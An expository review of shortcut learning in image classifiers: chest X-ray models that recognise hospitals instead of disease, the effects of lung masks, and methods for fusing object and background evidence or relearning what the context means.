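*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this problem with X-rays from three hospital systems. It used 112,120 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

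Some of this difference comes from the patients. Most Mount Sinai images were taken with portable machines, so they mostly showed very ill patients, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels also differed, since Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia even when the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

Zech and colleagues trained one network on the NIH images, one on the Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table shows each network's AUCs on held-out patients.

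| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled AUC can be higher because it is calculated from pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the pooled set, about 92% of the patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH. So roughly 74% of the pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a network can rank all of those pairs correctly by recognising the hospital.

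A rule that looks only at the hospital gets half credit for pairs from the same hospital and none for pairs where the sick patient is from the NIH and the other from Mount Sinai. Its AUC works out as

AUC = (0.92 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.86.

Zech and colleagues ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. Within either hospital, the same ranking would have an AUC of 0.5.

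A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of the Indiana images. The corners were especially informative, partly because technicians place a metal marker there to show left and right, and the marker's style varies between hospitals.

A mask would remove the marker, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. Zech and colleagues divided the network's feature map into 49 squares and found that, in an average NIH image, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some of those squares must cover the lungs, but the count probably overstates how much of the signal is in the lungs themselves, because each square also contains information from its surroundings.

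The same problem can occur within a single hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those of its emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%, respectively.

### When a better internal score means a worse model

To test whether networks exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients. In each set, half the patients came from the NIH and half from Mount Sinai, and 5% overall had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals.

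| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The external ranking is the reverse of the internal one. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, recognising the hospital didn't help predict pneumonia, and the network had the lowest internal AUC and the highest AUC in Indiana. The Indiana images include only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each external AUC is uncertain by about ±0.09. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to reject a method just because it lowers the internal score.

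### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

COVID-19 datasets had an extreme version of this problem because the positive images often came from entirely different sources than the negative ones. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this design to see what networks learn from it.

Their first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 images from an online collection, many of them cut out of scientific publications, with the NIH's 112,120 images from before the pandemic. The second, meant to be closer to ideal, combined 96,270 images from the Spanish collection PadChest with 1,596 COVID-19 images from hospitals in the same region. The researchers excluded some types of image, such as side views, from both datasets.

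Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but lost half of their predictive performance on the second dataset. Networks trained on the second dataset also did well on its own images and poorly on the first. Drawing both classes from the same region was therefore not enough to make the networks work on the other dataset. The Spanish collections came from different periods, and one came from a single hospital while the other came from several.

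DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks, which might be less able to learn complicated shortcuts, did no better. Some Spanish patients might also have tested positive without visible signs in their lungs, but counting only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not eliminate the drop.

They also swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about one million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the COVID-19 image. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the COVID-19 image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score as much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners also raised its score, because patients in the two sources were positioned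 differently.

A lung mask would remove the markers and the shoulders, but the position of the lungs in the frame would still show how the patient was positioned unless the program also cropped the image. The networks also used the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, and the edge of a lung mask follows both.

These networks probably did learn some real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative model to make negative images look like COVID-19 images, it changed the markers and also made the lungs cloudier. They conclude that real signs account for only a minority of the networks' performance. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that such shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding more data does not necessarily help.

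### Lung masks and the source of the image

Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, tested what happens when a classifier receives only the lungs. They collected 2,678 X-rays from eight sources and sorted them into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. They used a segmentation model to outline the lungs, slightly enlarged each outline, blackened everything outside it and cropped the result. They then trained three kinds of network on the whole images and, separately, on the segmented ones.

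The study reports F1 scores. *Precision* is the share of positive answers that are correct, *recall* is the share of actual cases that the model finds, and the F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On held-out images from the same sources, the best F1 score (where 1 is perfect) for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 with whole images to 0.83 with segmented ones. For other pneumonia it fell from 0.91 to 0.89, and for normal images it barely changed.

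Teixeira and colleagues nevertheless consider the segmented version more trustworthy. For each test image, they made a heat map of the regions that influenced the network's prediction, then averaged the maps. For networks trained on whole images, these regions were often the upper corners, where many X-rays have printed text such as "AP Portable". For networks trained on segmented images, they were the lungs.

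The saliency maps for whole images are good evidence of a shortcut. The maps for segmented images are less informative, because a network has little to respond to except the lungs when everything outside them is black. Viviano and colleagues' experiments with saliency penalties also showed that a map highlighting the right region does not ensure accuracy on shifted data.

A more informative experiment trained networks to classify images by source instead of by disease. Segmentation lowered their F1 score from 0.93 to 0.78, so it removed some of the information about the source. But the networks still recognised images from one source, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) pneumonia detection challenge, with an F1 score of 0.91. That challenge supplied most of the normal images.

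Differences in how sources process their images may explain part of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast distinguish COVID-19 images from negative ones in COVIDx, a widely used collection also assembled from several sources. Masking out the background leaves the sharpness and contrast of the lungs unchanged. Source and disease were also closely linked, so the networks may have recognised the RSNA images partly because most of them show healthy lungs.

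Teixeira and colleagues then trained networks on COVID-19 images from one collection and tested them on those from two others, and then did the reverse. The F1 scores were 0.77 and 0.70. They ran this test only with segmented images, so without scores for whole images, the result cannot show whether segmentation helped. The negative images in both halves also included RSNA images, which networks could still recognise, so a network could have done fairly well by treating anything that looked like an RSNA image as negative.

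### Whole and segmented X-rays from other hospitals

Bassi and Attux (2022), in *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, trained one network on whole X-rays and another on X-rays with everything outside the lungs suppressed, then tested both on images from other hospitals. The training set had 1,295 images from healthy patients, 1,295 from patients with pneumonia and 396 from patients with COVID-19. The external test set had 50 images of each class. Its COVID-19 images came from Hannover Medical School in Germany and the rest from Stanford University Hospital.

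| Correct answers | Whole image | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, out of 50 | 43 | 38 |
| Pneumonia, out of 50 | 24 | 32 |
| COVID-19, out of 50 | 44 | 48 |
| All, out of 150 | 111 (74.0%) | 118 (78.7%) |

The AUC, averaged over pairs of classes, rose from 0.906 to 0.917. Bassi and Attux also estimated how uncertain the accuracies were, given so few test images. The mean estimated accuracy was 76.1% with segmentation (95% interval 69.5% to 82.6%) and 71.7% without it (64.6% to 78.6%).

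Both networks classified the same images, so the wide overlap between these intervals doesn't by itself settle whether the overall gain is real. That depends on the images that only one network classified correctly. The published counts imply at least 17 of them, because the whole-image network got five more healthy patients right, while the segmented network got eight more pneumonia patients and four more COVID-19 patients right. If there were no others, the segmented network was right on 12 and the whole-image network on 5. A fair coin tossed 17 times gives a split at least that uneven about 14% of the time. More disagreements would weaken the evidence further, so the gain could easily be chance.

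The two networks also made different kinds of errors. The whole-image network classified 20 ill patients as healthy, while the segmented one did so for only 10. But the segmented network classified 12 healthy patients as ill, compared with 7 for the whole-image network. In a clinic where 80% of patients are healthy and the rest are split evenly between the two diseases, the same error rates would give an accuracy of 82.4% for whole images and 76.8% for segmented ones. Whether the segmented network is better depends on who gets an X-ray and on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to raise a false alarm.

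Several features of the design limit what the comparison can show:

- The segmented network had an extra normalisation step between the mask and the classifier, which might have helped it independently of the mask.
- Bassi and Attux used 87 other images from Hannover and Stanford to choose training settings and decide when to stop. A developer usually has no such images from the hospitals where the model will be used.
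- In the test set, every COVID-19 image came from Hannover and no other image did. Neither network could have learned Hannover's own markers in training, but a cue common to both sets of COVID-19 images could still have helped.

The mask prevented only a small part of the drop between hospitals. Bassi and Attux had obtained internal accuracies above 90% on similar data, both with and without segmentation. They cite an earlier study in which segmentation lowered internal accuracy by about one point, and suggest that the mask had removed a bias that helped in that internal test. Their own result fits this explanation but is too uncertain to confirm it.

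### Lung nodules and the appearance of ribs

In *Development of Debiasing Technique for Lung Nodule Chest X-ray Datasets*, Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) studied nodules, small round spots that can be early lung cancer. They trained networks on a Japanese collection of 154 chest X-rays with nodules and 93 without. After equalising the contrast, they tried six combinations of masking the lungs, cropping closely around them, and using another network to make the ribs fainter.

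The researchers also removed difficult images from the training collection, a process they call pruning. In each round, they split the collection into four parts and trained four networks, each with a different part held out. All four networks then classified every nodule image, and the researchers removed the one they misclassified most often. They repeated this until only 93 nodule images were left.

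| Processing | Internal AUC, all images | Internal AUC, after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised contrast only | 0.676 | 0.935 |
| Fainter ribs | 0.704 | 0.926 |
| Lung mask | 0.726 | 0.881 |
| Lung mask, fainter ribs | 0.749 | 0.903 |
| Lung mask, close crop | 0.707 | 0.910 |
| Lung mask, close crop, fainter ribs | 0.742 | 0.905 |

The segmentation mask lowered the internal AUC from 0.935 to 0.881 after pruning, but raised it from 0.676 to 0.726 with all the images included. Horry and colleagues' conclusion that segmentation alone made the internal results worse therefore holds only after pruning. The gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, so neither change is strong evidence.

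The scores after pruning are hard to interpret because the researchers removed images that the networks got wrong. The AUC is the average, over all nodule images, of the share of nodule-free images that score lower. Suppose the 61 removed images scored higher than only 35% of the nodule-free images on average. Removing them would then raise the AUC from 0.676 for the whole collection to 0.89 for the remaining 93 nodule images, without any further learning. Twenty radiologists averaged 0.833 on the full collection, so a network with 0.935 on the easier images has not necessarily outperformed them.

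For the external test, Horry and colleagues used an American collection of 280 X-rays from 157 patients, leaving out four images whose lung masks had failed. Networks trained with equalised contrast alone did not transfer at all, and adding only a lung mask also worked poorly. With the mask, the close crop and the fainter ribs together, the network classified 89% of the images correctly.

Every patient in that external collection had lung cancer, so the 89% is a detection rate, and a program that answered "nodule" for every X-ray would score 100%. The test also cannot show that masking alone made the network worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones. A network with a lower detection rate might also raise fewer false alarms, which can only be measured on healthy patients.

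The results suggest that masking the lungs might not be enough because it leaves in the ribs that cross them, and ribs generally looked more prominent in the American images than in the Japanese ones. In the external test, detection improved mainly when the program made the ribs fainter, and masking helped only when combined with that step.

### Comparing both versions at another hospital

The table summarizes the study designs and main results. Sample sizes are for the test images, except for DeGrave and colleagues, where they are for the two full datasets before exclusions.

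| Study | Sample | Input compared | Internal result | External result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | 30,450 internal, 3,807 external | Whole images only | AUC 0.931 | AUC 0.815 |
| DeGrave and colleagues | 112,528 and 97,866 | Whole images only | High | Half of the performance lost |
| Teixeira and colleagues | About 540 internal | Whole and segmented | COVID-19 F1 0.94 whole, 0.83 segmented | F1 0.77 and 0.70, segmented only |
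| Bassi and Attux | 150 external | Whole and segmented | Above 90% for both in earlier tests | 74.0% whole, 78.7% segmented |
| Horry and colleagues | 247 internal before pruning, 276 external | Six kinds of processing | AUC 0.676 whole, 0.726 segmented, before pruning | 89% detection with all steps, no healthy patients |

If a classifier scores lower after masking on images from the hospitals it was trained on, the mask may have removed a shortcut or real evidence of disease. The next table uses invented accuracies to show why researchers can't tell which with many study designs.

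| What the mask removed | Internal, whole | Internal, masked | External, whole | External, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A printed label that only one hospital uses | 94% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Fluid outside the lung outline | 94% | 83% | 92% | 81% |

The internal results are the same in both cases, and so are the external results for masked images. Only the external result for whole images differs. A *paired external test* measures both external figures on the same patients. The developer trains one network on whole images and another on masked images in otherwise the same way, and then gives each network its own version of every image from the new hospital. The benefit of masking is

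benefit = external accuracy with masking − external accuracy without masking.

In the invented example, this is +9 points when the mask removed a label and −11 points when it removed fluid.

Each network has to receive the kind of image it was trained on, unlike in Sourget and colleagues' external test.

A smaller drop in AUC between the internal and external tests does not by itself show a benefit, since a network that guesses at random has no drop. In Zech and colleagues' study, the network trained on both hospitals had the largest drop, from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana, but also the highest external AUC of the three. The networks trained on one hospital dropped by less than 0.05 but reached only 0.725 and 0.756. With 39 positive cases at Indiana, the order of the three is uncertain, but a developer choosing a model for that hospital would care about the external score, not the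 size of the drop.

The external images should also include both ill and healthy patients from the same hospital, so that the classifier gains no advantage by recognising the source. Images on which the segmentation model fails need to stay in the test, because a clinic would have to handle them too. If the program uses the whole image when segmentation fails, the test should do the same.

Most of these studies had fewer images than they needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true benefit of 4.7 points, as in Bassi and Attux's test, a study would need about 400 external images if the two networks disagreed as rarely as their counts allow. It would need about 700 if only one network was right on 20% of the images. These figures are for overall accuracy, and a reliable result for each disease would require more images.

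Even a good result in a large paired test wouldn't prove that a network relies on signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If sex and COVID-19 were related in the same way at both hospitals, a network could use the patient's sex to improve its score in the external test too.

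Some of these shortcuts, such as using pacemakers to detect enlarged hearts, would work at almost any hospital but can still be useless for finding undiagnosed cases. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that detects a pneumothorax by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. New patients in an emergency department don't have the tube yet. A lung mask wouldn't reliably remove the tube from the image, since it often lies across the lung. The external test therefore has to include patients at the stage of care where doctors would use the model.

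### Signs of disease outside the lung outline

The benefit of a lung mask also depends on the disease. Horry and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot find nodules in the regions of the heart, the diaphragm or the space between the lungs, because the mask hides those areas. The lung masks of Bassi and Attux also leave out the part of the lung behind the heart.

Pruning may have hidden some of the errors that masking caused. Two of the five nodule images that Horry and colleagues list as hardest to classify showed a nodule behind the heart. If a mask removes a nodule but the image keeps the label "nodule", a network will probably misclassify the image. Pruning will then remove the image from the collection, so the final score won't count the error.

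A rectangle around both lungs keeps more of this evidence, because it includes most of the heart between them. Rajaraman, Kim and Antani (2020), in *Detection and visualization of abnormality in chest radiographs*, used such a rectangle for a network that separates normal from abnormal X-rays. Their abnormal class included enlarged hearts and fractures as well as lung diseases. A fracture in the shoulder or at the outer edge of the ribs could fall outside the rectangle.

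The size of the rectangle still depends on the lung mask, so an error in the mask can cut off part of the lung. For this reason, Rahman, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Machine-Learning-Enabled Diagnostics with Improved Visualization of Disease Lesions in Chest X-ray Images*, added a margin of 10 pixels, about 4% of the width of their 256-pixel masks. That should be enough for small errors along the edge, but not when the segmentation model misses a large area of diseased lung.

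Choosing a crop is harder when a network detects several conditions at once. Zech and colleagues trained theirs on nine findings, including enlarged hearts and hernias, because learning them together improved the training. A mask that keeps only the lungs would remove much of the evidence for those two findings but leave most of the evidence for pneumonia. A developer could use a different crop for each condition, or keep the whole chest and remove only the corners and the printed text. But keeping the whole chest would leave in the subtler traces of the hospital that Zech and colleagues found across most of the image.

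Doctors sometimes draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole before removing it, so a network trained on skin images could learn that ink predicts melanoma. Cropping to the mole would remove only the ink that doesn't touch it. Doctors judge a mole partly by its border and diameter. A mask cut exactly along the outline hides how the mole fades into the surrounding skin, and enlarging every crop to the same size hides the diameter. Leaving a strip of skin around the mole would preserve the border, and a developer could give the network the diameter as a separate number.

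## Using context without depending on it

Developers can also supply the background separately, just as they can supply the mole's diameter. They can use a separate model to factor it into the answer, then limit its influence or relearn what it indicates in each new setting.

### Objects that need their surroundings

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Segment to Recognize Robustly*, object to calling every regular link between an object and its background "spurious". In one of their examples, a dog is photographed with its owners, who may be the best clue to which dog it is. In another, a spectacled bear's facial markings are partly hidden, and its surroundings help identify it because it is the most herbivorous of all bears. But they also show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

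Before deep learning, object detection researchers treated such context as ordinary evidence. They used which objects tend to appear together, how those objects are arranged, and which kinds of object can appear in a given scene.

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) measured how much a neural network could learn from backgrounds alone. They covered each object in ImageNet with a black rectangle and trained AlexNet, an early deep network, on the 289,031 training pictures where at least half the image remained. It classified 14.4% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among the 1,000 classes. Some of this accuracy may come from the size and proportions of the rectangles.

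They then merged the classes into 127 broader ones and compared the networks with human volunteers.

| Visible part | AlexNet | People |
|---|---|---|
| Object only | 75.3% | 81.3% |
| Background only | 41.7% | 18.4% |

People did better than the network when they could see the object and much worse when they couldn't. The network had an advantage on backgrounds because it had trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures with black rectangles, and the volunteers presumably had not. Still, the result shows that backgrounds hold information people don't readily use.

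The network trained on backgrounds did better when the object was small, while the networks trained on objects or whole pictures did better when it was large, so background and object evidence complement each other. A network trained on whole pictures classified only 3.8% of the background-only pictures correctly. Ordinary training therefore seems to leave much of the background's information unused, as on ImageNet-9.

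Accuracy rose when Zhu and colleagues combined their networks by adding up their weighted outputs. Their version without hand-drawn rectangles averaged each network's output over 100 proposed regions per picture. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) point out that this takes a lot of computation and that the averaging may account for much of the gain.

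### Separate models and a small fusion rule

Segment to Recognize Robustly applies the same idea with newer segmentation models:

1. A detector finds the object from a text prompt such as "mushroom", and Segment Anything outlines it.
2. One network classifies the object and another classifies the background. A third can classify the whole picture.
3. A small *fusion rule* combines their outputs.
4. If the program finds no object, it uses the whole-picture network's answer.

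Softmax turns each network's class scores into probabilities. Networks are often too confident, so the researchers usually divide the scores by a number *T*, the *temperature*, chosen to make the probabilities fit the validation data better. One fusion rule is a weighted average of the scores:

combined scores = *α* × object scores / *T*₁ + (1 − *α*) × background scores / *T*₂

The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1, and the developer picks the value with the highest validation accuracy. Another rule uses a confidence threshold *t*:

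answer = the object network's answer, if its confidence exceeds *t*
answer = the answer of the more confident network, otherwise

A developer can tune *t* in the same way or set it by hand to limit the background's influence.

Suppose the two classes are "waterbird" and "landbird", both temperatures are 1, and the background network gives "waterbird" a probability of 95% for any lake. The object network gives "waterbird" 10% for a clearly visible landbird and 40% for a distant waterbird that is hard to make out. With two classes, averaging the scores amounts to averaging the log odds.

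| Rule | Clear landbird at a lake | Distant waterbird at a lake |
|---|---|---|
| Object network only | 10% waterbird | 40% waterbird (wrong) |
| Weighted average, *α* = 0.5 | 59% waterbird (wrong) | 78% waterbird |
| Weighted average, *α* = 0.7 | 34% waterbird | 65% waterbird |
| Threshold, *t* = 80% | Landbird | Waterbird |

Any *α* from 0.58 to 0.87 classifies both birds correctly. But if the distant bird were a landbird that looked the same, both networks would return the same probabilities, and every rule that classified the waterbird correctly would misclassify the landbird. Fusion therefore protects against a misleading background only when the object is clear.

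### Results on fungi, dogs and Hard ImageNet

Janouskova and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. FungiTastic contains photographs of fungi, and accuracy on it is averaged over species, so rare species count as much as common ones. Stanford Dogs has 120 breeds with no strong link to their surroundings. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes strongly linked to their backgrounds. The researchers added two test sets to it, one of 226 pictures with unusual backgrounds, such as a volleyball on snow, and one of 99 pictures with nearly uniform backgrounds. The fourth dataset was the computer-generated dogs of Spawrious.

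The last column is a control that combines two networks, both given whole pictures. On Hard ImageNet, the fifth column also includes the whole-picture network.

| Test | Whole picture | Object | Background | Object and background | Object and whole picture | Two whole-picture networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 43.5% | 44.0% | 23.8% | 46.7% | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| Stanford Dogs | 88.5% | 90.0% | 50.8% | 89.7% | 91.5% | 90.3% |
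| Hard ImageNet, original | 97.3% | 94.2% | 96.2% | 98.0% | – | 97.9% |
| Hard ImageNet, unusual backgrounds | 80.9% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 84.3% | – | 83.9% |
| Hard ImageNet, uniform backgrounds | 89.7% | 90.1% | 89.5% | 92.3% | – | 90.9% |
| Spawrious | 38.7% | 95.4% | 2.4% | 88.4% | 84.2% | 38.1% |

The best combination beat the single networks everywhere except on Spawrious. But combining any two networks usually raises accuracy, because their errors partly cancel, and this accounts for most of the gain. On fungi, adding the object network to the whole-picture network raised accuracy by 5.2 points, while the control, adding a second whole-picture network, raised it by 4.3. On Hard ImageNet with unusual backgrounds, the method beat the control by half a point, or about one picture out of 226.

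Better outlines would improve the results. In the researchers' class-by-class comparison on unusual backgrounds, cropping to the object gained 5.5 points with hand-drawn outlines, and the combination gained 8. With automatic outlines, cropping lost 1.1 points and the combination gained 3.5. The researchers' table of overall accuracies implies larger gains with hand-drawn outlines on the same test, 7.4 points for cropping and 9.7 for the combination.

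One reason for the difference is that the program isn't given the object to look for in Hard ImageNet. It prompts the detector with the three classes that the whole-picture network ranks as most likely, so the object network can't help if the right class is not among them. The detector also finds nothing in about a tenth of the pictures. Without the fallback to the whole-picture network, the object network's accuracy on the original test set drops from 94.2% to 81.1%.

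The background network reached 50.8% accuracy on Stanford Dogs, which is surprising because breeds have little to do with scenery. The likely cause is the mask's outline, as on ImageNet-9. When Janouskova and colleagues blackened a rectangle instead of the object's exact shape, accuracy fell to 8.1% on dogs and from 23.8% to 10.6% on fungi. Some of what the combination gains from the "background" therefore probably comes from the object's silhouette.

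### A mushroom recognised by a hand

The fungi dataset also has a case in which the background network was right for a bad reason. It identified a mushroom with high confidence although the mushroom was blacked out, probably because of a hand in the picture. The training set contained a photograph from another year with a similar hand, a very similar viewpoint and a mushroom of the same species.

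The whole-picture network was also right and very confident, so a fusion rule that follows the more confident network would have accepted the answer. But the same person could pick a poisonous mushroom the next day, and the hand would still suggest the earlier species. Janouskova and colleagues therefore advise against eating a mushroom when the object network is uncertain, however confident the other networks are. This check requires separate networks, because with a single network trained on whole pictures, you can't tell how much of its confidence comes from the mushroom.

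Fungi are linked to their surroundings, since many species need particular conditions and often grow in groups. A developer can supply some of this context without using background pixels. FungiTastic records the habitat of each find, the material the fungus grew on and the month. The researchers calculated how often each species occurs with each of these values and adjusted the network's probabilities accordingly.

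| Added information | Whole picture | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 44.0% |
| Habitat | 47.3% | 48.2% |
| Growing material | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Month | 45.2% | 45.8% |

Habitat raised the object network's accuracy by 4.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for the background network. The gain can't come from averaging two networks, since there is only one. A hand in the photo also can't influence the answer through a habitat field that says "beech forest". However, somebody has to record the habitat, and species may occur in different habitats in another region.

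### A fusion rule with no fitted weight

In their 2025 paper, Janouskova and colleagues replaced the outlines with rectangles and dropped the separate background network. A detector proposes several rectangles and gives each one a score *w* for how much it looks like an object. The classifier then labels each crop with some confidence *p*, and the program keeps the crop with the largest *w* × *p*. The final step compares this crop with the whole picture:

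answer = the crop's label, if *w*(crop) × *p*(crop) > *w*(top) × *p*(whole picture)
answer = the whole picture's label, otherwise

Here *w*(top) is the highest object score in the picture. If the chosen crop has that score, the weights cancel and the method picks the label with the higher confidence.

Two pictures show why this can work, because CLIP's more confident answer was right for both. It labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but the whole picture "car" with 80%. In the other picture, it labelled a crop "apple" with 99% confidence and the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%.

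The table gives results for a small ConvNeXt without further training. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. The last column is for a centre crop, the common practice of trimming the edges of every picture without looking for an object.

| Test | Whole picture | Object crop | Combination | Centre crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
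| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| CounterAnimals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |

The combination did at least as well as the whole picture on every test. However, trimming the edges alone achieved most of the gain on CounterAnimals and ObjectNet, so much of the improvement there may come from enlarging the object a little. Finding the object made a large difference only on ImageNet-A, which contains difficult photographs.

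On Hard ImageNet, the detector often chose the wrong object. Janouskova and colleagues identify detection, not the fusion rule, as the method's main limit. SigLIP2, a newer model trained on captioned pictures, lost 5 points on ImageNet when given only the crop. Combining the crop with the whole picture recovered the loss and added 0.3 points.

The rule also brings back some reliance on the background. On Spawrious, a network trained on crops scored 94.3%, but combining it with the whole-picture network lowered the score to about 83%. The whole-picture network had learned the scenes and remained confident when they changed.

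### When the background misleads and the weight is old

The 2024 experiments on Spawrious tested a fusion weight set on data from before the backgrounds became misleading. During training, each dog breed always appeared in its own scene. In the test pictures, the scenes were swapped, but the validation pictures came from the training set, so their scenes still matched the breeds.

| Network or rule | Validation | Shifted test |
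|---|---|---|
| Object only | 99.8% | 95.4% |
| Background only | 99.9% | 2.4% |
| More confident of the two | 100.0% | 42.1% |
| Weighted average, tuned *α* | 100.0% | 40.0% |
| Learned weight for each class | 100.0% | 49.4% |
| Threshold | 100.0% | 88.4% |

Both networks were almost perfect on the validation pictures, so nearly any *α* would have looked equally good. The weighted average's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 47 points across runs. This is roughly what would happen if two of five runs put most of the weight on the dog and the other three on the scene.

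The threshold rule did much better because the background can change the answer only when the object network's confidence is at most *t*. It still scored 7 points lower than using the object alone. All the rules scored about 100% on validation, so validation accuracy gave no reason to prefer this one. A developer would have to choose it out of caution, or have some pictures to test on in which the scene and the breed don't match.

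### Relearning what the background means

In the break-even example, a rule that reversed the meaning of a misleading background would have lost no accuracy. But the developer first has to find out what the background now indicates, and labels from the new setting are often unavailable.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) shows how to do this with unlabelled data. The method divides the input into *stable features*, whose relationship with the label is the same everywhere, and *unstable features*, whose relationship with it changes. The stable features might describe the bird and the unstable ones the scene. A predictor that uses only the stable features labels the new pictures. A second predictor is then trained on these imperfect *pseudo-labels* to learn how the unstable features relate to the label in the new setting.

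For two classes, 0 and 1, the procedure has five steps:

1. The stable predictor gives each new picture a probability of belonging to class 1, which serves as its pseudo-label.
2. The program estimates how often the pseudo-labels are right in each class, *ε*₀ and *ε*₁. It needs no true labels if the stable predictor is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right in 70% of the cases where it is 70% confident.
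3. A new predictor learns to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features.
4. The program corrects this predictor for the errors in the pseudo-labels:

   corrected probability = (predicted probability + *ε*₀ − 1) / (*ε*₀ + *ε*₁ − 1)

5. It combines the stable and unstable predictions by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of class 1.

For example, suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common at a new site, but 90% of the birds beside water are landbirds, and the pseudo-labels are right for 80% of each class. Among the birds beside water, the share with the pseudo-label "waterbird" is then 10% × 80% + 90% × 20% = 26%. The correction gives (0.26 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.10, which is the true share. If the stable predictor gives a distant bird beside water a 60% chance of being a waterbird, the combined odds are 1.5 × 1/9 = 1/6, or a probability of 14%. The program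 has used the scene to correct the same predictor that supplied the pseudo-labels.

This works only if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label within each setting. For example, waterbirds that look like landbirds must be no more likely than other waterbirds to be on land. Young gulls could violate this condition if they looked less like waterbirds and also spent more time in fields.

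Eastwood and colleagues use a simple example to show why some such assumption is necessary. The stable and unstable features are two independent coin flips. In one world, the label is 1 only if both coins show heads. In another, it is 1 only if the stable coin shows heads and the unstable one shows tails. The unlabelled data is identical in both worlds, and so is the relationship between the stable coin and the label. No method could tell from this information which side of the unstable coin goes with a label of 1.

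The stable predictor must also do better than chance. In principle any advantage is enough, but a weak predictor needs far more data. With *ε*₀ = *ε*₁ = 0.8, an error of one point in step 3 becomes 1.7 points after the correction. When both are 0.55, it becomes 10 points.

The stable relationship must also hold in the new setting. A change in class frequencies, such as waterbirds becoming much rarer, would bias the pseudo-labels unless the developer corrected for it.

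### How well relearning works

Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on two synthetic datasets. In both, the stable feature predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while the unstable feature was usually correct in training but wrong 90% of the time in the test. The second dataset was designed to violate the independence assumption. They also used PACS, which contains the same kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and tested the method on each style after training on the others.

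| Test | Ordinary training | Stable features only | With relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, assumption holds | 9.9% | 74.7% | 89.2% |
| Synthetic, assumption violated | 11.6% | 74.9% | 88.6% |
| Photographs | 93.0% | 93.7% | 95.8% |
| Art | 79.3% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| Cartoons | 74.3% | 73.7% | 76.6% |
| Sketches | 65.4% | 69.7% | 71.8% |

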